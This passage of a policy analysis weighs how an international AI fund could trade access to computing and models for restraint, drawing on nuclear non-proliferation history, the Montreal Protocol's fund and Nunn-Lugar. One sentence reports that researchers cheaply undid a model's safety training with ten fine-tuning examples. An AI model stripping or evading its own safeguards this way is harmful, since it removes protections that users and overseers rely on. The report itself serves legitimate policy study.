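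An AI fund could withhold only some of the benefits it might share. Sastry and colleagues note that suppliers can physically keep chips from a user, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict. A fund can therefore attach conditions to computing time. If it spent the same money on an open-weight model, every country could download it, including those that refused to sign, and C would be zero.

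Payments can also work alongside penalties. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) credits the success of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly to compensation and the threat of trade restrictions. India joined after it was offered payments and saw its potential export market shrink, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

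In the worked example, trade restrictions that cost outsiders $1 billion would lower the benefit needed for joining from $3.5 billion to $2.5 billion. If members caught cheating faced the same restrictions, the benefit needed for compliance would fall from $4 billion to $3 billion. Barrett stresses that restrictions have to cover both groups, because otherwise a country could join to escape them and then ignore the rules. He also warns that harsher penalties are usually less believable, and that countries may retaliate if they consider an agreement unfair.

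The value of the outside option, A, depends on how many others have joined. If China stays out and sells AI freely, a country that refuses the fund's terms can turn to Chinese suppliers. If China joins, A shrinks for everyone. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, show that linking trade to a shared goal can create a tipping point, where a country does better inside the agreement only once enough others have joined.

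In a laboratory experiment, groups of players voted on whether to link trade to a shared goal. In some groups, one vote could impose the link on everyone. These groups tried linking them more often but were less likely to end up cooperating. Other groups needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. They tried it less often, succeeded more often when they did, and were better off overall. Laboratory players are not governments, but the result suggests that an AI fund should delay its tougher conditions until enough countries, and especially enough suppliers, have agreed to them.

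### Would the provider keep its promise?

Governments have good reason to doubt that a promised benefit would arrive. *Side Payments in World Politics* observes that payments between states promote cooperation only if the promise to pay is credible, and asks what could make such an agreement binding when no court can enforce it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that breaking one's word is impossible or costly. A commitment becomes credible when others believe it will be kept.

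A country that doubts the benefit will arrive needs a larger offer to accept restraint. If the country in the example sees only an even chance of receiving the benefit, it values each promised dollar at 50 cents. The offer needed for joining then doubles to $7 billion, and the offer needed for compliance doubles to $8 billion.

If a leading state promises yearly payments to a rival that stops developing AI, the promise becomes less credible the further ahead it extends. The rival falls further behind each year, so the leader has less to fear from it and eventually has no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee this and would resume its research just before that point. The leader can foresee that too, and would stop paying even sooner. Stafford and Trager find that for some parameter values in their model, this reasoning extends back to the start, so the two sides never make the deal.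 A single large payment doesn't help, because the rival can take the money and continue racing.

Sharing knowledge can avoid the problem by keeping the gap from widening. The laggard can then still threaten to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise, as the abstract of *The IAEA Solution* explains. Stafford and Trager mention API access to a model as another way to compensate a laggard without sharing how the technology works. But the laggard would still fall behind, and the provider could cut off access at any moment.

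The threat to withdraw a benefit may be no more believable than the promise to provide it. In the model, d is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat and the fund then acts. If inspectors catch 80% of cheats but the fund cuts off only half of them, d is 0.4 and securing compliance takes $5 billion. Kyoto's members could suspend a cheating country's right to trade emission permits, but Barrett doubts they would have done so in some important cases. Suspending a large seller, for instance, would have raised prices for every country that needed to buy. An AI fund might also hesitate if cutting off a government meant closing a hospital's diagnostic service or cancelling a large contract with an American cloud company.

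A promise to share the gains from much more powerful AI is the least credible kind, because a state with a decisive lead might not fear punishment for breaking it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says hard commitments to share benefits are probably technically infeasible and suggests studying softer ones as a way to build trust. A soft commitment might reassure a rival slightly, but a government would be reckless to dismantle a valuable programme in return for one.

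Regular instalments are easier to trust because each side can stop as soon as the other does, but they work only while there is another payment to lose. The UN report suggests closing its fund once it has met its goals. That makes sense for a fund that builds national AI centres, but a country that had accepted limits on its AI development in return for the money would have no financial reason to respect them after the last payment.

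## What did trading nuclear technology for non-proliferation achieve?

Since the 1950s, governments have offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to use it for weapons. This trade brought inspectors into nearly every country's civilian nuclear programme. But nobody has shown how many weapons programmes it prevented, and some recipients later built bombs. The terms became strict only when the main suppliers agreed to demand the same conditions, which took decades.

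### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to a UN commission that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide. The authority would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material. It would license safer work, such as research, and help countries use nuclear energy peacefully.

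Baruch drew on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a group of American officials and scientists had written that spring. The report concluded that atomic weapons need the same industry and technology that people want to raise their standard of living (quoted in Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). If each government kept its own plants and inspectors only watched them, a government could expel the inspectors and start making bombs. That would be harder if an international body ran the plants.

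The United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share its knowledge, but only in stages, as the controls began to work. Other countries would have to accept the controls first, and no member of the Security Council could veto punishing a country that broke them. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy nuclear weapons before working out the controls, and it insisted on keeping its veto.

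Both plans required one side to act first and trust the other. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet scientists would have stopped weapons work while American bombs still existed. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check that no other country was building them.

At the end of 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members approved Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could block, and it never took effect. The Soviet government was close to getting a weapon it badly wanted, and had little reason to believe the Americans would give up theirs. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

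### Atoms for Peace

The United States first tried to keep nuclear technology secret. A 1946 law stopped it from sharing the technology even with Britain, which had helped develop the first bombs, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN. Governments would give uranium and other bomb material to an international agency, which would use it in medicine, farming and electricity generation. That material would no longer be available for weapons.

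The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown, 2012) says it was meant to make countries safer by reducing their reasons to pursue nuclear weapons. The agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and also runs safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone is diverting it to weapons. *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* (Roberts) notes that it isn't clear which of the agency's aims should take priority. The large international stockpile that Eisenhower imagined never appeared, and most help went directly from one government to another.

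Safeguards became a condition of that help. A country that received a reactor through the IAEA had to let inspectors check the reactor and its fuel. The United States put similar terms in its own agreements and later handed much of the inspection work to the agency. In a 1957 report, which Miller quotes, the National Security Council expected that American dominance in civilian nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards.

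These early safeguards were programme conditions, because they covered only what the supplier had provided. A country could accept inspections at an American reactor and still run a plant it had built itself without inspections.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, added an arms-control condition. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. Under Article III, they must also accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. The article also forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material involved.

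Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out the benefit to members. It recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing countries. Members also promise, in Article VI, to negotiate towards disarmament.

### A right or a reward?

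Many developing countries believe the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entitles them to civilian nuclear technology, so they object when suppliers add conditions. At an NPT conference in 2005, Egypt, Indonesia and others accused suppliers of illegally denying peaceful technology to members, according to *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, a 2008 dissertation by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. The wording of Article IV helps their case, because it says that nothing in the treaty affects the right to peaceful nuclear energy, which implies that countries had this right before they signed. They have also already given up nuclear weapons, so a new condition can seem like a change to the terms after the deal was made.

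The dispute is most serious over enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. The same machines can produce reactor fuel, which needs only a few per cent, and weapons material, which normally needs about 90%. As a 2011 Carnegie Endowment commentary points out, IAEA safeguards let a country make even highly enriched uranium, as long as it declares the material and lets inspectors monitor it. A country can therefore come close to being able to build a bomb without breaking its safeguards agreement.

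NPEC's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* disputes that Article IV gives members a right to make their own nuclear fuel. During the treaty negotiations, Britain, Sweden and a few developing countries argued against allowing it, and other countries failed to get an explicit right to the "entire fuel cycle" into the text. The negotiators never settled the question, and governments have argued about it ever since.

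Many countries also link their own obligations to those of the nuclear powers. A 2010 Carnegie Endowment study of disarmament found clear evidence that many countries without nuclear weapons would refuse stronger safeguards unless the nuclear powers made progress towards abolishing theirs. The NPT conference in spring 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (Horovitz and Schneider, 2026) argues that this failure is not catastrophic for the treaty. It notes that the nuclear powers also benefit from the treaty, because it limits how many countries have nuclear weapons and helps the nuclear powers maintain influence over their allies.

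If an AI fund's founding document promised members a right to computing time, members could raise the same objection whenever the fund tried to add a condition.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, according to *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), which used data on more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. The effect was stronger for countries that faced security threats, and it extended to help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help leaves a country with people and equipment that make a bomb cheaper to build, and therefore more tempting.

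Fuhrmann's dissertation gives detailed results from an earlier version of this work. For each country and year, he counted the agreements that had so far entitled the country to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. He then estimated how each extra agreement changed the "hazard", roughly the chance that a country without a weapons programme will start one that year, controlling for wealth, industry, military disputes and other factors.

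Each agreement raised the hazard by 11% or 12%, depending on which of two published lists is used to date the weapons programmes. The increases multiply, so a country with many agreements could have a much higher hazard. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year it started a weapons programme according to one of the lists. Those eight extra agreements, at 11% each, would have more than doubled its hazard.

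However, the risk of a country starting a weapons programme was very low to begin with. In Miller's data, it was about 0.25% a year for countries without a working power reactor, so an 11% increase would bring it to 0.28%. Having a long-standing military rival mattered far more in Fuhrmann's results, making the risk nearly ten times as high.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the controls. When Fuhrmann included only the number of agreements, each agreement raised the hazard by less than 2%. With the controls added, the result under one of the two lists was significant only at the 10% level.

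Research suggests that the kind of nuclear help a supplier gives may matter as much as the amount. Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to get nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" assistance, such as bomb designs or help with enrichment plants, but found no such effect for ordinary civilian aid. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help. According to Miller's summary, the paper linked weapons programmes to the agency's aid on the fuel cycle, which includes making and processing nuclear fuel.

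Miller disputes the idea that nuclear energy leads to weapons. Using data from 1954 to 2000, he found that countries with a working nuclear power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme each year, compared with 0.25% for other countries. When he also counted reactors under construction, the pattern reversed, with 0.51% for countries with reactors and 0.20% for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

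Miller then ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for factors such as wealth and industry. In seven of them, countries with nuclear energy were less likely to seek weapons, but none of the results was statistically significant. Among countries that had sought weapons since 1954, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes acquired them, compared with three of the eight without.

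Miller suggests two reasons why reactors may not lead to bombs. A country with a nuclear energy programme has visible buildings, foreign contractors and usually inspectors, so outsiders are more likely to notice secret weapons work. Such a country also has more to lose from sanctions, because most reactors need imported fuel. Only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor when he was writing, and 11 of them belonged to the same group of suppliers.

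Miller's percentages imply that his comparison rests on only about 15 weapons programmes, one of which began in a country with a working power reactor. He acknowledges that so few cases make a real effect hard to detect.

Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. A country that receives training and a research reactor gains skills without becoming dependent on foreign fuel. But if it gets a tenth of its electricity from imported uranium, it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers.

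Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civilian cooperation may often make it harder for a developing country to build weapons. This is plausible in some cases. For instance, foreign training can help a country's best physicists find better jobs abroad, and a government that wants a bomb needs them at home.

### Who gets help, and why

Countries that receive nuclear help may already be more likely to want a bomb, because suppliers don't choose recipients at random. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* finds that governments give civilian nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to support the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to build ties with other democracies. A country with dangerous enemies may therefore attract more help and also have more reason to seek weapons. Nuclear help would then be correlated with weapons programmes even if it had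 no effect on them.

A government that has secretly decided to build a bomb may seek civilian nuclear help to get the technology. Fuhrmann tried to allow for this in his dissertation by estimating two equations together, one for the help a country received and one for its pursuit of weapons. He still found that help increased the pursuit of weapons.

This method needs factors that affect how much help a country gets but don't directly affect whether it wants a bomb. The price of oil may be one, since countries want more nuclear energy when oil is expensive. But Fuhrmann also used rivalry with a superpower, which could easily make a government want nuclear weapons. His test makes reverse causation less likely to explain the whole result, but doesn't rule it out.

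The same problem makes it hard to measure whether the NPT works. In the dissertation, treaty members had about a 90% lower hazard of starting a weapons programme under one list of dates, but no statistically clear difference under the other. Countries that didn't want nuclear weapons had less reason to stay out of the treaty, so even a large difference could reflect what they already wanted. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether statistics can separate the treaty's effect from those existing preferences.

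These studies also don't compare help given under strict conditions with help given under weak ones, which would be the most useful comparison for AI funds. Fuhrmann concludes that safeguards don't seem to be enough to separate civilian from military uses. But he counted agreements without comparing their terms, so his results can't show whether stricter terms would have worked better. Individual cases give a better idea of how much the terms mattered.

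### India's test and the rules that followed

In the 1950s, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes but did not have to accept international inspections. It extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own plant, and in May 1974 it used the plutonium in a nuclear explosion. India, which had not joined the NPT, called the explosion "peaceful" and said it had kept its promise.

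The condition failed because nobody had defined "peaceful" precisely or arranged for inspectors to check. Suppliers soon began to fix both problems. In 1974 they drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear items they would export only under IAEA safeguards, according to an article on the history site Bunk. The main exporters also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. Superpowers also pressed their allies to give up any nuclear ambitions, and offered military protection to those that did.

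In the 1970s, the United States also objected to planned sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller reports that in every case it stopped at least some of the exports or got stronger safeguards.

In 1978, the United States began to require countries to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied, before it would export to them. This turned a programme condition into an arms-control condition, even for countries outside the NPT. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt the same policy until 1992, 18 years after India's nuclear test.

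The delay mattered because a country facing one strict supplier could look for a more lenient one. Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) connects the spread of nuclear weapons to how well the great powers cooperate in regulating nuclear trade. Seven countries got the bomb in the early Cold War, but only two did in the late Cold War. Since then, one country has acquired nuclear weapons and another has given them up. This pattern is consistent with tighter supply rules slowing the spread, though military alliances may explain some of it. Gheorghe expects nuclear weapons to spread more as power is divided among more countries. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2026) similarly predicts that American rivalry with Russia and China will make cooperation harder.

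Suppliers also make exceptions for countries they want as partners. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the 1992 policy at the request of the United States, although India still had nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT. Fuhrmann argues in his dissertation that suppliers had already helped countries with poor records for decades when it suited their strategy. An AI fund whose main donors also wanted the recipients as allies would face the same pressure to overlook broken promises.

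### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not tell the IAEA about its main reactors until 1992. That year, the agency's analysis suggested the country had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs, Miller reports. North Korea refused some inspections and threatened to leave the treaty.

Under the Agreed Framework, an October 1994 deal, North Korea froze its reactor at Yongbyon and the plant that could extract plutonium from its fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to organise the supply of two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

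The deal exchanged benefits for restraint in steps. North Korea did not have to fully satisfy the inspectors about its past activities until much of the reactor construction was finished, but it had to do so before it received the most important nuclear parts. It had to dismantle its old plants by the time both new reactors were complete. Neither side had to hand over everything first, which made this deal much more acceptable than the Baruch Plan.

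Neither side fully kept the deal. Work on the new reactors fell years behind, and an American-led consortium did not start building the first one until 2002. Oil often arrived late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it. Meanwhile, North Korea acquired equipment for enriching uranium, which offered another route to a bomb. Some of it came from a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

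In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

The freeze stopped North Korea from making new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and inspectors could confirm this. But about 8,000 used fuel rods remained in storage there, and North Korea extracted plutonium from them after the freeze collapsed. Inspectors also had no access to the secret enrichment work, so the chance of detecting cheating was high for plutonium but low for enriched uranium.

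North Korea's departure also showed that a country could use its treaty membership to get nuclear technology, then leave and keep it. In 2008, South Korea joined the United States in calling on all countries to stop nuclear cooperation with any state that left the treaty, according to an article by Ford. South Korea also wanted such states to destroy or return what they had acquired as members. An AI agreement could require departing members to do the same with chips, though not reliably with model weights.

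### The fuel bank

A country that can rely on foreign suppliers for fuel has less reason to build an enrichment plant. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes the many proposals that governments and experts made in the 2000s to guarantee such supplies. The result closest to Eisenhower's idea is the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2019. It can hold 90 tonnes of uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor.

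The bank is the kind of multilateral fund that AI proposals often describe. Governments and a private organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gave about $150 million to set it up and run it. The Initiative gave $50 million of that, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett.

A country has to meet several conditions to buy from the bank:

- It has lost its fuel supply for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial, such as a political embargo, and cannot buy replacement fuel elsewhere.
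- It has an agreement in force that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of declared nuclear material, and the agency's board is not considering any problem with the country's safeguards.

The country must also pay the market price in advance and use the uranium only to generate energy. It doesn't have to give up enrichment. Many developing countries had objected to any scheme that would weaken their rights under Article IV, so the rules explicitly leave those rights intact.

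The IAEA could apply these rules fairly easily because it already had safeguards agreements and inspectors, which a new AI fund would lack. The conditions also require little of most countries that run power reactors, because those countries have already accepted full safeguards under the NPT. No country appears to have bought fuel from the bank yet. The bank can still be useful as insurance, but it is hard to show that it has persuaded any country not to enrich uranium.

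Bilateral deals have secured stronger commitments. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel in return for access to American nuclear technology. American officials called this the "gold standard", but few other countries have accepted it. The United States could ask for a real sacrifice because it was a powerful supplier dealing with one willing buyer. A fund that needed the support of many governments settled for a condition that most of them already met.

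### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Computer chips are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear technology. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Suppliers might therefore find it easier to agree on rules for AI chips than they did for nuclear equipment.

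Chips are also much easier to smuggle than reactors. One network smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to US Justice Department figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

A finished AI model is even harder to control, because anyone who has its weights can copy them at almost no cost. A country that leaves a nuclear agreement still needs uranium, factories and years of work to make more bomb material. Gomes reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public AI models by 2025. By then, people could run compressed versions of some of them on ordinary computers.

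Both technologies have civilian and military uses, but nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, test how enriched it is and look for traces of undeclared work. An AI model has no measurable property that, like 90% enrichment, points to military use. The same model could help one person fix a security flaw and another exploit it. Changing a model's behaviour can also be very cheap. In one experiment that Gomes describes, researchers weakened an OpenAI model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. A rule that recipients may use a model only for peaceful purposes would be as vague as India's promise to Canada, and harder to check.

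AI also differs from nuclear technology in who owns it. The US government owned nearly all of the nuclear knowledge that Baruch offered to share, but private companies own most frontier AI. A government would have to pay them, persuade them or pass new laws before it could promise their models to another country. Even when a government makes such a promise directly, delivery can be delayed. North Korea was still waiting for its reactors eight years after signing the Agreed Framework.

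The speed of change in AI may be the most awkward difference for anyone copying the nuclear model. Belfield acknowledges that the nuclear system took decades to build, and that his plans would make much less sense if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing that frontier AI needs. The price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI system from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024, according to Stanford figures in Gomes's paper. The IAEA's fuel bank opened almost nine years after the agency's board approved it. Over a similar period, a model that an AI fund had planned to offer as a reward could become free to download.

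## What have other treaty funds and aid programmes shown?

International funds have most often changed what governments do when they paid for a specific step that outsiders could check and that someone powerful in the country already wanted to take. The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the best example, though trade restrictions and new technology also helped. Development aid has a much poorer record of changing a government's wider policies, and at least one major lender asks less of governments that also receive aid from China.

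### Why the ozone treaty needed a fund

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used to put out fires. These chemicals destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, but industrialising countries wanted more CFCs because they were cheap and safe to handle. Forecasters expected China and India alone to account for a third of world consumption by 2008, according to DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000).

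At first, the treaty mainly offered developing countries more time. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*. The treaty mentioned financial help but set no amount. Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world that had joined before the London negotiations on a fund.

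Countries that stayed out of the treaty faced trade limits. *Article 4* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat) required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing members could not export them to non-members. These limits gave countries that bought their CFCs abroad a good reason to join. They put less pressure on China and India, which had their own factories. DeSombre points out that the two countries could have supplied other non-members and formed a separate trading bloc.

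In London in June 1990, the members agreed to create a fund of up to $240 million for its first three years, with a quarter of the money coming from the United States (Los Angeles Times, *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000*, 1990). They started with $160 million and promised to add $40 million if China joined and another $40 million if India did. When China announced in June 1991 that it would join, they raised the total to $200 million, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991).

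In London, the treaty's members set up an interim ozone fund from January 1991, so it did not have to wait for governments to ratify the treaty amendment that would make it permanent (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision II/8*). An AI fund could begin the same way, but only if it had a treaty to build on. The ozone fund's recipients had already accepted binding cuts, or had to accept them to get the money.

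The fund pays "incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment to use a different coolant, the fund may pay for the equipment but not for the rest of the factory. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. If the committee can't agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so donors can't add a condition that most of the recipients' representatives oppose.

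### How China and India came to join

Chinese ministries disagreed about whether to join the Montreal Protocol, according to interviews in Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. The planning commission thought China could not afford to replace CFCs. The ministry in charge of refrigerator factories wanted to join, because members would stop buying Chinese refrigerators containing CFCs if China stayed out. The ministries eventually agreed that China should not sign until the treaty included money and technology for developing countries. China ratified in June 1991, a year after members agreed to provide both.

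The money also changed who had influence inside the Chinese government. The national environment agency was fairly weak, and managing the fund's projects brought it staff, equipment and foreign training. Its officials had a personal interest in showing that China was complying. A ministry is unlikely to support a condition as strongly if it brings more work and no more resources.

India was more reluctant. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) describes fears that India would depend on substitutes it could not make, and complaints of "green imperialism". Two-thirds of India's users of the chemicals were in small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to find. India joined in 1992, and Pfluger concludes that it did so because the treaty was the best way to get help and avoid trade sanctions.

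### Paying for results in China

To get money, a country had to write a national programme, set up an office to run it and report its production and use of the chemicals every year. China did all this promptly. But Zhao and Ortolano report that its consumption was then 65% above its own 1996 target and its production 94% above.

One reason was that the fund paid for separate projects. A factory could take a grant and stop using CFCs while another that used them opened nearby. In 1996, China asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others, according to DeSombre. The fund refused. It had also decided that plants built after August 1995 would not qualify for help, so that nobody could build a plant in order to be paid to close it.

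The fund then began to pay for whole industries. Under this approach, which China first used for halons in 1998, a country received money each year as long as the industry's total fell on schedule, so a new factory would count against the target. China met its 1999 deadline for freezing CFC use, and *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* attributes its success largely to this change. Better local enforcement probably helped too. Until 1997, the national agency had left out local environment offices, and some industrial ministries had a reason to exaggerate their use of the chemicals, because higher use could bring in more money.

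An AI fund that paid a laboratory to stop a dangerous project would have the same problem if another laboratory could continue the work. The fund would have to measure activity across the whole country, which is much harder for AI than for halons.

The fund's entry conditions could also backfire. China wanted help to find out whether its farmers could manage without the pesticide methyl bromide before promising to phase it out. Apart from a couple of early projects, China could not get that help until it had made the promise. It still had not ratified the relevant amendments when Zhao and Ortolano were writing. A country unsure whether it can run an AI accident-reporting system might hesitate to commit to one for the same reason, so a fund might do better to pay for a trial first.

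### When donors don't pay

Developing countries also negotiated a condition on the donors. Under paragraph 5 of Article 5, developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology. If a country has taken all practicable steps and still can't comply because the help was inadequate, it can notify the treaty's secretariat. The members must consider the case at their next meeting, and until then nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country.

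Under this clause, the other members decide what happens when a payment is late, so a country can't cancel its obligations on its own. But donors that break their promises may lose the cuts they wanted.

Recipients had reason to want this protection. In December 1994, the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Zhao and Ortolano report that some experts suspected rich countries of paying more slowly once developing countries had ratified. Sharma (1995) complained in *The phase continues* that India expected the phase-out to cost the fund about $2 billion but had received just over $10 million by mid-1995.

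The amount is in dispute again. The fund now also helps countries cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals but warm the climate. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money, allAfrica later reported. That is at most 57% of the estimated need and well below the record $965 million for the previous three years, a figure from KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

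A reverse condition would suit an AI fund that asks for accident reporting. If the fund stopped paying for a country's reporting office, that country could reasonably stop sending reports. Attaching one to an arms-control condition would be much riskier, since few governments would want a late payment to excuse another country for training a model that helps design pathogens.

### Money, trade limits or cheap substitutes?

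By 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which had paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries and credits itself with helping to end the use of CFCs and halons across the developing world. Worldwide, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, KT Press reports.

There is a strong case that the fund brought in China and India. The trade limits had been in the treaty since 1987, and neither country joined until the members had also agreed to pay. But the limits probably made the money more effective. China's refrigerator exporters already wanted to join, and the fund helped win over the ministries that didn't. The limits also became a greater threat to non-members as more countries joined, so a country that could ignore them in 1989 could not do so as easily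 in 1992.

DeSombre disputes the common view that the treaty succeeded because companies already had cheap substitutes. The American company DuPont had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and started again only in 1986, once negotiations were under way. Many of the replacements then sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs.

To test whether the Montreal Protocol spurred innovation, Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. She compared these counts with those for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987, there were few patents or articles on the substitutes, and the numbers were flat. The treaty then led to an increase of about 400% in patents and 500% in articles, although another statistical method gave increases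 of only 135% and 180%. Patents rose gradually after the signing, whereas they should have jumped immediately if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

So the treaty helped create the substitutes that later made it cheap to comply. Pfluger still has a point that the stakes were low. Factories had to replace one group of chemicals with another, and people buying refrigerators hardly noticed. A government would certainly notice giving up a military AI system, and it may have no substitute to buy.

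Most of the money also went to the countries whose behaviour mattered most. The ozone fund has approved about $3.7 billion for countries that use larger amounts of the chemicals, and only $350 million for those that use little. The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI would favour the countries with the least AI, so it can't be expected to restrain a dangerous activity as effectively as the ozone fund did.

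Checking compliance was easier for ozone too, because the chemicals end up in the air. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. The next year, other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

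Official records still leave gaps. Developing countries are ahead of schedule in cutting hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an intermediate group of chemicals, but every year from 2014 to 2024 they reported making more than they used, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). In July 2026 the fund decided to pay for pilot projects to improve monitoring of the atmosphere (Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026). Such monitoring wouldn't detect a secret AI training run, which doesn't leave behind a gas that scientists in another country could measure.

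### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

An arms-control condition is closer to the bargain the United States offered the former Soviet republics. In late 1991, the Soviet Union was breaking up with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. Congress had just rejected a plan for $1 billion of general aid, because many members did not want to send money to an old enemy during a recession. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed narrower funding to secure and destroy the weapons, which the Senate approved by 86 to 8. The law let the Pentagon use up to $400 million of its existing budget, and the programme later became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction.

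Before a country could get help, the president had to certify that it was committed to spending its own money on dismantling weapons, letting Americans verify their destruction and not reusing the nuclear material in new weapons. The country also had to be committed to respecting arms-control agreements and human rights, so the law combined conditions on the dismantling work itself with much broader ones.

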